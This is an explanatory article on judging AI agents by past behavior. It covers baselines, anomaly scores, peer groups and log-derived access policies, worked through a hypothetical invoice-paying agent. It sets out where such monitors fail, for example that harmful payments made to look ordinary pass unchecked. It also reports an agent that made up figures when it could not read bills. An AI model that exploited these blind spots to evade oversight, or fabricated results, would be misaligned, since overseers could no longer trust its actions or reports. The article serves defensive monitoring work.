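# Using an organization's past behavior as the baseline for judging AI agents' actions

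## What it means to judge an agent by past behavior

An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions in other systems, such as reading files, updating records or sending payments. Organizations that deploy agents have to decide which of those actions to allow without supervision. One common method is to use software that compares what the agent is about to do, or has just done, with what the organization's staff, accounts or earlier agents did before. The software lets familiar actions through and flags unfamiliar ones, sends them to a person or blocks them. Banks and computer security teams have used this method for decades to detect the use of stolen cards and passwords, and security companies began selling it for agents in 2025.

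### An agent that pays invoices

A manufacturer, for example, might have paid its suppliers for years and kept a record of every payment before giving the job to an agent. When an invoice arrives by email, the agent reads it, looks up the supplier, checks the purchase order and sends the money. Each step is a tool call, which is one action through an outside program, together with its inputs and the reply. When the agent looks up a supplier, the input is the supplier's name and the reply is the bank account on file. A trace is the ordered record of all the tool calls in one task.

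The manufacturer is invented, but agents do this kind of work in practice. Bramwell (2026), in *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot*, reported that the payments companies BILL, Visa and Billtrust had launched a pilot in which agents pay approved invoices from start to finish.

Suppose the manufacturer has paid a cardboard box supplier sixty times over five years, always between $3,800 and $4,600, in the first week of the month, and into the same bank account. Those facts form a baseline, a statistical description of past behavior against which to compare new actions. The company might then let the agent pay any invoice that fits the pattern without anyone checking it. The set of actions an agent may take without review is called an envelope. This envelope comes from the baseline, but a manager could also set one by hand, with a rule such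 as "nothing over $500".

### A rule, a reviewer and a record

Now the box supplier sends an invoice for $9,800.

The company has a written rule that two people must sign for any payment above $10,000. The invoice is under the limit, so it passes. The rule has the advantage that anyone can read it and predict how it will apply, but it covers only the cases its author thought of, which did not include boxes.

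A reviewer, either a clerk or a second AI model, judges the content instead. A clerk, for example, opens the purchase order, sees that the company doubled its order ahead of the holidays, and approves the payment. Of the three approaches, only this one addresses whether the company owes the money. But it is slow, and it is reliable only when the clerk is paying attention.

Comparing the sum with past payments gives yet another result. The software flags the payment because it is more than twice the largest amount the supplier has ever received. Nobody had to write a rule about boxes for the software to do this, but the comparison provides no evidence about whether the boxes arrived.

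Actual products combine these approaches. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes an invoice agent for the accounting program Business Central. When the agent creates a record for a new vendor, a fixed rule blocks the record until a person unblocks it, and Microsoft notes that approval usually involves phoning the vendor's finance department. Human supervisors review the agent's drafts. The agent uses history only as a drafting aid and can fill in a new invoice's details from the vendor's earlier ones. Microsoft lists anomaly detection as an unsupported feature.

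An agent can use history to produce an action without anyone using history to judge that action. Using history for both makes the judgment less informative. An agent that fills in each invoice from earlier invoices will tend to produce drafts that look like them, whether or not the drafts are right, so a later check for resemblance is weaker evidence that a draft is right than it seems.

### Why organizations reach for history

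The main advantage of judging an agent by past behavior is that nobody has to list the bad actions in advance. A payment can go wrong in many ways. The invoice may be forged, or genuine but already paid. A bank account presented as the supplier's new one may belong to a stranger. A PDF may contain hidden instructions to send the money elsewhere. The manufacturer could write a rule for each of these and still lose money to a trick it hadn't anticipated.

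*An Introduction to Intrusion Detection*, Sundaram's survey of early software for spotting break-ins, describes the same difficulty. Systems that match activity against patterns of known attacks can catch many or all of the attacks on their list, but they are of little use against new methods. Anomaly detection starts from a profile of normal activity and flags whatever departs far enough from it. An expert interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect an AI system that has slipped out of human control, called anomaly detection the best available approach to threats that have not appeared before. The study also reports that generic anomaly detection has a mixed record in cybersecurity, where hand-curated patterns of known threats have historically worked better. These findings can both be true. If most attacks repeat old ones, a good list will usually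 outperform a good baseline, but the baseline is still useful for attacks missing from the list.

The other attraction is that the records already exist. Ramp, which sells expense and invoice software, says its invoice agent starts learning from a customer's existing bill history when it is activated. Records of an agent's own actions are also fairly easy to get. *TraceAegis* (2025), a research system for detecting abnormal agent behavior, needs only the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls, which an organization can log at the gateway between the agent and its tools. The organization doesn't need the agent's full prompts or internal reasoning, which it often cannot see.

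Existing logs, though, record what happened and seldom whether it should have happened. The manufacturer's ledger shows the amount and date of each payment, but not whether the company should have made it.

### Alarm and permission

Organizations use baselines in two ways that are easy to confuse. A baseline can serve as an alarm, which prompts someone to check unusual actions, or as a permission, which lets usual actions go ahead unchecked.

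An alarm for unusual payments and permission for usual ones rest on different claims. The alarm is worth having if unusual payments include enough bad ones to justify checking them. The permission is safe only if usual payments include so few bad ones that nobody needs to check them. A company can have excellent evidence for the first claim without having any for the second.

Suppose the manufacturer makes 10,000 payments a year, 20 of them harmful, and the software flags 300, including 15 of the harmful ones. If the company previously had only its written rules, the software gives it a chance to stop 15 harmful payments that the rules let through, in return for 285 unnecessary checks. Most finance directors would accept that. But suppose instead that a clerk used to check every invoice, and the company now lets payments the software doesn't flag skip the clerk. The software flags the same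 300 payments, but five harmful ones a year now go out without anyone having seen them, and the company is responsible for any loss the clerk would have prevented. The number could also rise, since anyone who learns that ordinary-looking payments go unchecked has a reason to make theirs look ordinary.

Sundaram wrote that a detection system "plays the role of an informant rather than a police officer". Some current guidance goes further. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* advises customers of Amazon's cloud service to build a baseline for each agent and to cut an agent off automatically when its behavior departs too far from that baseline. The software saves a snapshot of the agent's memory and pending operations, revokes its credentials and alerts the workflows that depend on it. AWS advises requiring more than one person's authorization to bring the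 agent back. This system is still an alarm, because it responds to unusual behavior and doesn't grant permission for usual behavior. But a false alarm now stops the agent and leaves a queue of unpaid invoices, whereas one from an informant would have wasted a few minutes of somebody's time.

Ramp's software contains a small permission of the other kind. It can turn a draft into a bill automatically if every applicable policy check passes and the agent has coded recent bills from that vendor accurately, meaning with the right accounting entries. Ramp withholds this permission when the vendor has limited history or past accuracy is low. Bills created automatically still go through all of the customer's normal approval steps. A record of correct coding supports this permission better than familiarity alone would.

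*Ramp Launches Accounts Payable Agents* (Bramwell, 2025) reports that the same product analyzes 63 pieces of data, including payment history, to flag suspicious invoices and changes to vendor details. Ramp said it had flagged more than $1 million in fraudulent invoices for early users in 90 days. That is decent evidence for using past behavior to raise alarms, but not for using it to grant permission, which would require a count of the fraudulent invoices that looked fine. The agents also use vendor history to recommend approvals, which falls somewhere between an alarm and a permission. The approver still formally decides, but after seeing a few hundred sound recommendations in a row, may well stop reading the invoices. The recommendation has then become a permission that nobody chose to grant.

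### Unusual and harmful

All of this turns on the fact that "unusual" and "harmful" are separate properties. The manufacturer's payments can have either one without the other.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual** | $4,200 to the box supplier, into the account on file | $2,900 for "consulting" to a firm that a manager secretly owns, the same as in each of the past 36 months |
| **Unusual** | $180,000 to a machine maker that the company has never paid before, for a press that the directors ordered | $41,000 to the box supplier's "new" account, after an email from an impostor |

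A baseline shows whether a payment is unusual, while the company cares whether it is harmful. Sundaram made the general point that harmful and anomalous activity overlap only partly, so a detector will flag some harmless events and miss some harmful ones. He considered the misses far more serious than the false flags.

Each consulting payment makes the next one look more normal, and after three years the payments are among the most regular items in the ledger. The same cell also holds items that aren't crimes, such as a subscription that nobody has used since 2023. An agent that learned from the ledger would keep renewing it.

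Behavior can also be unusual but harmless. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites a healthcare security leader who described authorized users who access a system several times in three months and then stay away for six months or a year. Software treats their return as suspicious, even though it is part of their job.

Some cases can't be classified until somebody reads them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, gave the example of an inventory agent. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls its listing tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalog. The agent causes no errors and breaks no explicit policy. The number of tool calls would be the same whether the user was doing a stocktake or copying the catalog for a competitor.

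Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a fast statistical pass that uses past behavior to pick out unusual sessions, followed by a slower analysis of what the agent was doing in them. Both run apart from the agent's live work to avoid slowing it down, so a payment may have gone out before any verdict arrives, and the system serves as an alarm. Sessions that look ordinary in the first pass mostly don't get the slower analysis. The manager's consulting invoice would probably never reach the stage that could examine what the consulting was for. Where an organization has no other review in place, the filter in effect permits whatever looks ordinary.

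### From login records to agents

The idea is over forty years old. *A Historical Perspective*, a textbook chapter on intrusion detection, begins its timeline in 1980, when James P. Anderson wrote in a technical report for a classified customer that audit records, the logs of activity on a computer, could reveal misuse. In 1985 the US Navy funded the research institute SRI to build a prototype, which combined statistics with written rules. Dorothy Denning presented *An Intrusion-Detection Model* in 1986 and published it in a journal the following year. In her model, software keeps a profile of each user's past activity, compares each new audit record with that user's profile, reports anomalies and updates the profile. Most later systems are variations on this model. SRI's successor system, NIDES, profiled users on more than 30 measures, including processor use and the commands they typed,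 and also used rules for known attacks.

Card issuers adopted the same approach in the 1990s, using software that kept a profile of each cardholder's spending and scored new charges against it. In the 2010s, security vendors extended profiles from people to machines and service accounts under the name user and entity behavior analytics, or UEBA. Exabeam, one of those vendors, introduced UEBA for AI agents in September 2025 (BetaNews, *Exabeam delivers greater insight into behavior of AI agents*) and expanded it in January 2026. Its product chief, Steve Wilson, argued that securing agents takes "more than brittle guardrails" and requires knowing what normal behavior looks like. Google released its system as a private preview in September 2026.

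In the classic cases of a stolen password or a stolen card, unusual behavior was evidence about identity, because the thief had different habits from the owner. The invoice agent that sends $41,000 to an impostor after reading a misleading email is the same agent as yesterday, with the same credentials. Its departure from past behavior may still be a useful clue, but it no longer suggests that someone else is using the account. Product announcements tend to pass over this difference.

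Abnormal AI, a vendor of behavioral security products, surveyed security professionals for a report that Pogorelec summarized in November 2026. More than 81% said their organizations rely on behavioral anomaly detection to a major or extensive degree, and 43% named AI agents as the area where they would invest most over the next two years. About 76% keep baselines for user sign-ins, while roughly half keep them for AI agents. About two in five said their organizations could establish and maintain a baseline for normal agent behavior very or extremely effectively, and nearly half said they could not do so at all effectively.

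## How activity records become a limit on actions

Software turns activity records into a limit in six steps. It logs events, picks out features, builds a profile of usual behavior, scores each new action against that profile, compares the score with a threshold, and responds. Scoring involves most of the mathematics, but the choices made before and after it affect the outcome at least as much.

### From log to profile

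A log entry has to show who did what, to what, when and with what result. *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies* (Sanders and Yue, 2019) reprints an entry from Amazon's cloud service in which a user named Alice starts a virtual machine. The entry includes her user name, the operation, the time, the data center's region, her internet address and the software she used. If Alice has only started machines in one region, software can learn that from entries like this one.

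It is harder to tell who performed an action when agents are involved. An invoice agent may have its own account or work through a clerk's, and if the log shows only the clerk's name, nobody can build a reliable profile of the clerk or the agent. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) measured the effect of a similar gap by testing detection software on a simulated company of 200 people. Without the inventory that links devices to their owners, the software split the evidence about each person between two profiles and raised 64% more false alarms.

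The next step is to decide which details to include in the profile. Sanders and Yue's logs contained 1,748 distinct attributes, and most of their experiments used 15. They dropped values that never repeat, such as event numbers, and values that never change, because neither helps distinguish usual behavior from unusual behavior. They also grouped internet addresses by state or country, and software versions into ten bins, so that a browser upgrade wouldn't look like new behavior. The manufacturer would likewise ignore invoice numbers and keep the supplier, the amount, the bank account and the order of tool calls. Later steps can't use details the profile leaves out, so if it omits bank accounts, a payment of the correct amount to a thief's account will look normal.

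The profile can be as simple as a list of the suppliers each agent has paid, the average and spread of the amounts, and counts of how often one tool call follows another. Microsoft's *Create custom analytics rules for agent anomaly detection* suggests watching for an agent that works outside its normal hours, suddenly processes far more text or queries a data source for the first time. The organization also has to choose whose records go into the profile.

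Context can matter a great deal. In Canale's simulation, baselines that ignored the hour of day raised alarms over nightly backups and missed 12 of 14 attacks that copied data between sites. Baselines that accounted for the hour helped find 29 of 39 cases of bulk data theft with no extra false alarms, though Canale added them after noticing the gap. The manufacturer could keep a separate profile for each month, but with five years of records, its December profile would be based on only five months of data.

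### Scoring one action

The simplest score is the novelty of a pair, such as this agent and this supplier. If n is the number of times the agent has paid the supplier before, then

novelty = 1 if n = 0, and 0 otherwise.

This treats one past payment the same as five hundred. A graded version is 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of past payments. It starts at 1, drops to 0.5 after one payment and reaches 0.02 after forty-nine.

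For amounts, the usual score is the z-score, which measures how far a value lies from the average in units of the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose the manufacturer's freight company sends bills that vary with the season. Past payments average $4,000 with a standard deviation of $1,500, and now a bill arrives for $9,100:

z = (9,100 − 4,000) / 1,500 = 3.4

About one bill in 3,000 would be this large if the bills followed a bell curve, but sums of money seldom do. They can't fall below zero and are occasionally very large, so their distribution has a long right tail. A common remedy is to take logarithms first, so that amounts are compared by ratio. If the logarithms of the freight bills follow a bell curve, and the bills have the same average and standard deviation as before, $9,100 scores only 2.4, and about one bill in 140 is that large. With 10,000 such payments a year,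 a cutoff of $9,100 would flag about 70, compared with three if the amounts themselves followed a bell curve. Unusually small payments also stand out more on the log scale. A bill for $1,200 scores −1.9 on the original scale and −3.1 on the log scale.

Quantiles don't require assuming that the bills follow a particular curve. The software ranks the new bill among the old ones and flags it if it exceeds, say, 99% of them. Ranking is also less sensitive to extreme values. If one of sixty past bills had been for $30,000, the average and standard deviation would rise enough to cut the z-score of the $9,100 bill from 3.4 to about 1.3, but the bill would still rank second if all the others were smaller. However, estimating a 99% cutoff requires at least a hundred or so past bills, and $9,100 and $91,000 get the same rank if both exceed every past bill.

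Scores for the order of actions go back to *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996). They studied system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, read it and so on. Their software went through the record of a program running normally and listed which calls came one step after each call, two steps after, and so on up to a fixed lookahead. It then counted the pairs in a new record that were missing from that list. In their example, a normal record has eight calls and the software looks three calls ahead. Changing the fourth call produces 4 mismatches. The maximum for a record of length L and a lookahead of k is k(L − (k + 1)/2), here 18, so the mismatch rate is 4 out of 18, or 22%.

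Forrest and colleagues built their main profile from 112 test messages sent through the mail program sendmail, which generated over 1.5 million system calls. The profile needed only about 1,500 entries, and almost no new ones appeared after roughly the first 3,000 calls. With sequences of six calls, attacks on sendmail produced mismatch rates between 0.3% and 4.2%. These rates are low, but the normal mail the profile covered produced no mismatches.

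This method checks only whether a pair has occurred before. Forrest and colleagues suggested a Markov chain as a possible next step, in which each action has a probability that depends on the one before it:

P(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) = P(a₁) × P(a₂ | a₁) × … × P(aₙ | aₙ₋₁)

Suppose that after opening an invoice, the invoice agent looks up the supplier 98% of the time, then checks the purchase order 95% of the time, then pays 90% of the time. This usual sequence has a probability of about 0.84. Suppose also that after the lookup, the agent changes the supplier's bank details 1% of the time, and that it pays after 20% of those changes. That sequence has a probability of about 0.002. Every extra step multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one, so a long task scores low even if it is routine. Designers usually correct for this by averaging the log probability across the steps.

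The sequence model in Canale's study flags an action if it isn't among the ten most likely successors of the previous two, provided those two have occurred together at least twenty times. It ignores the time between actions. Forrest and colleagues also left out the values passed to each call, which would be a serious omission for payments. An agent that looks up a supplier, checks the order and pays produces the same sequence whether the money goes to the supplier or to an impostor. Detecting the impostor requires a novelty score on the bank account.

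### Combining weak signals

None of these scores is conclusive alone. Suppose that a clerk has always paid the freight company, so the agent's payment is also a new pair. The designers have given a z-score above 3 a weight of 0.5 and a new pair a weight of 0.4. One way to combine them is the noisy-OR rule. The software starts with a risk r of 0 and, for each signal of weight w, replaces r with

r = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

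The amount raises the risk, r, to 0.5, and the new pair then raises it to 1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.7. The order of the signals doesn't change the result. 1 − r represents the chance that everything so far has an innocent explanation, and each new signal multiplies this by the chance that the signal is also innocent.

That multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent, and often they aren't. If the freight company moves to a bank abroad, the software might raise separate signals for the new account, the new bank and the new country. If each signal scores 0.4, they combine to 0.78, although only one thing has changed.

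Canale used this rule to combine signals about each person, device or service. It raised an alert when the risk reached 0.7, provided that two different signals contributed or one weighed at least 0.5. The freight bill would just qualify for an alert. Noisy-OR can only raise risk, so trivial signals would eventually bring a busy agent to the threshold. To counter this, Canale made the risk halve every six hours. Lengthening this half-life from one hour to 24 raised false alarms from 9.7 to 120 a day.

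Canale's most effective refinement was to discount signals from rules that fire often. A signal with score s, from a rule that fires f times a day, gets a weight of s/(1 + f/10). A signal scoring 0.8 keeps a weight of 0.73 if its rule fires once a day, but only 0.2 if it fires thirty times. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, adding up the signals detected 2% of attacks, plain noisy-OR detected 10%, and noisy-OR with the discount detected 49%. The simulated company had about 35 attacks a day, far more than a real one would, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than the percentages.

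### Choosing a threshold and a response

A company can take a practical approach and set the threshold according to how many alerts its staff can handle. If the manufacturer's clerk can check six payments a week, or about 300 of the 10,000 made each year, the company would set the threshold at the score that the top 3% of last year's payments exceeded. The same threshold may produce more or fewer alerts next year. Canale set thresholds on three simulated companies, aiming for ten false alarms a day, and tested them on seven others. The better methods averaged between 8.7 and 11.0 false alarms a day, but each exceeded ten at two to four of the seven companies.

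When an action crosses the threshold, the software can record it for later review, ask a person whether to allow it, delay it or block it. A delay might mean holding a payment overnight, so that a clerk or a slower analysis has time to stop it before the money leaves.

To choose among them, the company needs the probability p that the payment is harmful, the loss L if a harmful payment goes through, the cost B of wrongly blocking a good one, and the cost A of asking a person. If the person always judges correctly, the costs are as follows.

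| | If harmless | If harmful | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Let through** | 0 | L | pL |
| **Block** | B | 0 | (1 − p)B |
| **Ask a person** | A | A | A |

Blocking is better than letting the payment through when

pL > (1 − p)B, or equivalently p > B/(B + L).

Suppose wrongly blocking the $9,100 freight bill costs $200 in late fees and apologies. Blocking it is then worthwhile if the probability of harm exceeds about 2%. If the freight company would instead leave a shipment on the dock, costing $2,000, the threshold rises to 18%.

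Using the risk of 0.7 as p would be a mistake. According to Canale, combined scores rank alerts but are not probabilities. One test of this is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes, where lower is better. The discounted noisy-OR scored 0.24, while always answering "50%" would have scored 0.25.

The company can estimate p better by counting how many past flagged payments were harmful. In the earlier example, 15 of the manufacturer's 300 were, or 5%. At that rate, letting the freight bill through has an expected cost of $455, and blocking it has an expected cost of $190, using the lower figure for a wrongful block. Asking a clerk, which takes $15 worth of time, is cheaper than either. But if the clerk misses half the harmful payments, the expected cost of asking rises to about $242, and blocking becomes cheaper.

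The same arithmetic applies to payments the software doesn't flag. Five of the other 9,700 were harmful, about one in 1,900. The expected loss on a $4,000 payment is therefore about $2, too little to justify a $15 check. But if the rate of harm is the same for large payments, any payment above roughly $29,000 is worth checking however familiar it looks, so a single threshold for all payments fails to account for L.

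A designer can also unintentionally set how a system weighs one kind of mistake against another. Canale trained a small language model to either close security alerts or send them to a person. For a harmless alert, the model got 1 point for closing it and nothing for sending it. For a real attack, it lost 1 point for closing the alert and got 0.5 for sending it. If p is the probability that an alert is a real attack, closing it scores 1 − 2p on average and sending it scores 0.5p, so closing scores higher whenever p is below 0.4. The rewards therefore favor closing an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack, which nobody running a security team would knowingly do. Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of the alerts about kinds of attack it hadn't seen, and afterwards it closed between 43% and 86% of them across six training runs. Canale calls the link between the rewards and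 this increase a hypothesis that the experiments can't test directly.

Automatic responses are faster than human review but contain fewer attacks. When Canale's software acted on a language model's verdicts, it contained 17 attacks in a median of 8.9 minutes and left people six alerts a day to review. Two of its 16 daily interventions affected harmless activity. When people reviewed every alert, 32 attacks were contained, but the median time was 28.7 minutes and the reviewers had 76 alerts a day. Canale concluded that automatic action suits a narrow set of cases where confidence is high and a mistake would do little damage.

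### Access rights drawn from usage logs

Organizations also use logs to decide in advance what an account can do. An agent whose account has no right to change bank details can't change them, even if a forged email persuades it to try. *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, a paper from Amazon, assumes that a policy should allow no more than the permissions observed while an application was running. Such a policy works like a novelty score with the strictest possible response, because the system refuses anything that isn't in the record.

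The cloud companies' own tools leave more room for judgment. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* describes a tool that reads up to 90 days of an account's logs and drafts a policy from the actions it finds. An administrator can add or remove permissions before putting the draft into force. This review matters because the logs have gaps, and the tool can't identify certain kinds of action, including reads and writes of individual stored files. The tool also reads entries for actions that the system denied, so a reviewer should check that the draft doesn't allow them.

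Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations* describes a tool that compares the permissions an account holds with those it used in the last 90 days and proposes removing the excess. By default the tool waits for 90 days of data. A customer can shorten this to 30 or 60 days for a single project, though the recommendations may be less accurate. A machine learning model also identifies unused permissions that the account will probably need. If accounts that use permissions A and B usually use C as well, the tool may leave C in place even if this account hasn't used it. The limit on an account therefore depends partly on what other people's accounts did. A person has to apply each recommendation, and Google Cloud says it can't guarantee that everyone will keep the access they need after a permission is removed.

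Operating systems have a similar method for individual programs. AppArmor, a security tool for Linux, keeps a profile of what each program may do. According to Novell's *AppArmor Modes*, its learning mode permits actions outside the profile and logs them. In enforce mode, it applies the profile. To create a profile, according to AppArmor's *AA-GENPROF(8)*, the user starts the program and exercises its functions while the tool keeps a log. According to AppArmor's *aa-logprof(8)* (2026), a companion tool then shows the user the logged accesses to allow or deny. SUSE describes a more flexible, less automated procedure for programs that keep running after a restart. Kubernetes' *Having fun with seccomp profiles on the edge* (2023) presents a tool that records which system calls a program makes when it runs in a container.

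A team could record an invoice agent in the same way, but the profile would cover only what the agent did during the recording. If the team recorded in March, the profile would omit the tax filings the agent makes in January, and enforcement would block them. The profile would also include anything improper the agent did during the recording, unless the person reviewing the log noticed it.

### How long to watch

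A longer recording reduces the first error, but the resulting policy also tends to grant rights the account will never use again. Sanders and Yue measured this trade-off on 4.7 million log entries from a software company, covering 38 people over 16 months. They drew up policies from one period, the observation window, and tested them on the next period. They counted a right as missing if the policy denied it but someone tried to use it, and as excess if the policy granted it but nobody used it.

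Their method learns rules about attributes, such as "this user may start machines from this country". Xu and Stoller (2014), in *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs*, had published what they believed was the first algorithm for deriving such rules from logs. Sanders and Yue's version finds frequent patterns in the log, turns each into a candidate rule and scores it:

score = coverage + ω × (1 − excess)

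Coverage is the share of the remaining log entries that the rule would permit, and excess is the share of all possible actions that it would permit without support from those entries. The administrator chooses ω, which sets how heavily excess counts against a rule. The software keeps the best rule, removes the entries that rule covers, and repeats until no entries are left.

Longer windows generally led to fewer missing rights and more excess ones, but the effect was slight. Sanders and Yue summarized each window by the area under a curve that plots needed rights granted against unneeded rights granted, where 1 is perfect. The area rose from 0.9963 for 7 days to 0.9985 for 15 and 0.9993 for 30, then fell to 0.9991 for 45 and 0.9987 for 60. The window mattered more for a simpler method that based each person's rights on the permissions people had used, because its length was the only setting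 that could adjust the balance between missing and excess rights. With windows from 3 to 120 days, that method produced a curve with an area of 0.9269, compared with 0.9973 for the attribute rules in the same comparison. With 30 days of data, the attribute rules could grant more of the needed rights than the simpler method did with 120 days.

These scores look better than they are. The measure of missing rights counts events, so if someone does one thing 9,999 times and another once, a policy that forbids the second still scores 99.99%, even if the second was the annual tax filing. A small percentage of unneeded rights can also be a large number, because most of the experiments had 510 million possible actions. At one setting, the policies granted 5% of the unneeded ones, or about 25 million combinations of user, action and circumstance that nobody went on to use. The study also infers need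 from use, so if the logs had included a theft, a policy that allowed it would have scored better.

Sanders and Yue left automated accounts out of the study because their behavior was so consistent that accurate policies could be written directly from the logs. In 2017 and 2018, when the company collected the data, an automated account typically ran a fixed script. An AI agent often has the same kind of account, but its actions depend on the text it reads, so its logs may be as varied as a person's.

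## Whose past behavior to compare an agent with

The manufacturer would want to know why a clerk opened supplier records at 3 a.m., but the same activity may be routine for an invoice agent. Before software can score an action, somebody has to choose a reference group, meaning the people, accounts or agents whose past behavior supplies the baseline. *Statistical Fraud Detection*, a review by Bolton and Hand (2002), explains that a profile of expected behavior can come from an account's own past or from similar accounts. For an agent working on behalf of people, there are at least five possible reference groups.

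| Reference group | What the comparison catches | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent's own past** | A sudden change, such as the agent's first payment abroad | Anything the agent has done wrong from the start |
| **Other agents of its kind** | One agent that differs from the rest, even if it always has | A fault that all of them share |
| **The person it acts for** | Requests outside that person's usual work | That person's own long-running misconduct |
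| **People in the same role** | Access to things the job doesn't involve | Harm that looks like ordinary work for the role |
| **The whole organization** | Actions that nobody there has taken before | Actions that are normal only for somebody else, such as a payroll clerk opening salary files |

### Using several groups at once

An organization can use more than one of these comparisons. Microsoft's UEBA service in Sentinel, its security monitoring product, uses the past 180 days of history to check whether an action is new for the user, whether it is uncommon among the user's peers, and whether anyone in the organization has done it. It uses only 10 days of history to judge whether the action is uncommon for the user. *Who Do I Belong To?* (Lin, 2016), an article for Exabeam, describes scoring a first-time action as more or less suspicious depending on whether the user's peers typically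 do it. It is less worrying for the manufacturer's invoice agent to open the table of import duties for the first time if the agents at its other plants open it every week.

The software also needs a way to choose each user's peers. According to Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)*, Sentinel ranks each user's 20 closest peers using information such as shared security groups and mailing lists. Small groups count for more, since two people on a six-person list probably have more in common than two people on the all-staff list. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) describes separate baselines for marketing, finance and research staff, and another for each user based on their last 14 days. Splunk, another security vendor, offers some groups based on the organization chart and others based on similar behavior.

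Grouping people by the organization chart works badly when people with the same title do different jobs. Grouping by behavior can put an account that has always misbehaved with others that do the same, which makes it look normal. The chart may not help much with agents, because they may have no job titles and belong to no mailing lists. The manufacturer would probably do better to group agents that have the same task, instructions and tools.

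### Peer-group analysis

Card fraud researchers developed a method called peer-group analysis, for which Bolton and Hand's review cites their own 2001 paper. It compares an account with others that used to behave like it, and shows whether the account has departed from them as they all change. An ordinary profile compares the account only with its own past.

Weston, Adams and colleagues (2007), a team that included Hand, described a version for bank cards in *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group analysis*. It works as follows:

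1. Divide the history into equal periods and summarize each account in each period by its average transaction, its number of transactions and how widely its spending is spread across types of merchant. With eight periods, this gives 24 numbers per account.
2. Rescale the numbers so that periods are comparable, then find the accounts whose numbers are closest to the target's. These are its peers.
3. Every midnight, summarize the past seven days for the target and for its 100 closest peers that were active in that week.
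4. Measure how far the target is from the peers' average, and flag it if the distance exceeds a threshold.

The distance in the last step is

d = √((y − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (y − μ))

where y is the target's three numbers, μ is the peers' average and C is their covariance matrix, which describes how much the peers vary and which measures tend to rise together. With only one measure, d is the size of the z-score, calculated from the peers' current week instead of the target's past.

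Suppose a clerk at the manufacturer usually makes 50 payments a week, with a standard deviation of 10, and makes 90 in the last week of December. Compared with the clerk's own past, the z-score is 4. But if the clerk's peers average 85 payments that week, with a standard deviation of 8, the z-score compared with them is only 0.6. Another clerk with the same history and peers who still makes 50 payments that week would look normal against their own past, but would be 4.4 standard deviations below the peer average. That clerk may be ignoring invoices or paying them by some other route.

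Weston and colleagues tested the method on about 4,000 card accounts that had no fraud for three months. In the fourth month, 6% of them were defrauded. The researchers also ran the method using all other accounts as each account's peers. They concluded that using peer groups could reveal frauds that did not stand out from the whole population. However, they had selected accounts with more than 80 transactions, so the result may not hold for seldom-used accounts.

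The method also depends on the quality of the peer group. Defrauded accounts among the peers can increase the group's spread and make another fraud look normal. To reduce this problem, Weston and colleagues kept only the 75% of peers that were closest to their own peer groups. They also measured how closely each group had followed its target account over time, because some accounts have no good peers. The method doesn't test inactive accounts, so it never flags a long period of inactivity.

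Agents that do the same task seem natural to compare with one another. If one of the manufacturer's three invoice agents starts reading personnel files and the other two do the same work without them, the work doesn't require those files. But three is a small group, and if the agents are built on the same model, the same forged invoice may mislead all of them. An update to that model can also change all three at once, so that none stands out.

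### From people to agents

Weston and colleagues noted that accounts with few transactions are unlikely to track accounts with many. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use clerks as an agent's peers.

TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an opinion piece by an Exabeam executive, notes that agents, unlike people, may also work around the clock, use dozens of services within seconds and generate a lot of activity during a normal task. The author concludes that each agent needs its own baseline. The argument is sound, although Exabeam sells such baselines. Microsoft's security software normally uses interactive session, device and location information to judge whether to trust a person, but the company notes that an agent can gain access without it.

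The features worth measuring differ between people and non-human accounts. In Canale's simulated company, the profiles of people included new devices, new applications and rarely used hours. The profiles of services and other non-human accounts included new destinations for outgoing data, new connections between services and abnormal volumes of calls.

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared how 48 human workers and four agent setups did 16 office and computing tasks. On tasks that both completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time and 96.4% fewer actions. The agents were 2025 models, so the exact figures are out of date.

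The fall in actions is surprising, because Sharif (2026) says agents generate events at 10 to 1,000 times the rate people do. Sharif's paper, *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)*, proposes a way to monitor agents and gives no data for this figure. Much of the disagreement probably comes from what counts as an event. Wang and colleagues counted people's keystrokes and clicks, while an agent could type an entire file in one action. Company logs usually record other events, such as each customer record opened. If a person and an agent opened the same records, and the agent took 88.3% less time, the log would show the agent opening them about 8.5 times as fast. Ten such agents running at once would have a combined rate about 85 times a person's.

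The level of detail also determines how similar the work looks. Wang and colleagues found that people and agents shared 83% of the main steps in a task and almost always did them in the same order. Their more detailed steps were mostly different. Agents used programs for nearly everything, and their detailed steps matched 34.9% of the steps of people who also used programs, but only 7.1% of the steps of people who didn't. A baseline built from clerks' behavior might therefore correctly show that an agent should check the purchase order before paying, but if it also described how clerks move through screens, it would flag almost everything the agent did.

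Matching the main steps is weak evidence that the agent did them properly. In one of the tasks, an agent that couldn't read images of bills made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet. A log of its main steps would look the same as a careful clerk's, with bills going in and a spreadsheet coming out.

### Four thousand records a day

An agent's activity can look ordinary or alarming depending on whether the company divides it among the people the agent serves or counts the agent as one employee. Suppose an agent looks up customer records on behalf of 100 employees and opens 4,000 a day. Employees used to open an average of 40 a day each, with a standard deviation of 15 between them. The agent opens 40 records per employee served, which matches the old average. If the company compares all 4,000 with a single employee's past activity, the agent's z-score is 264.

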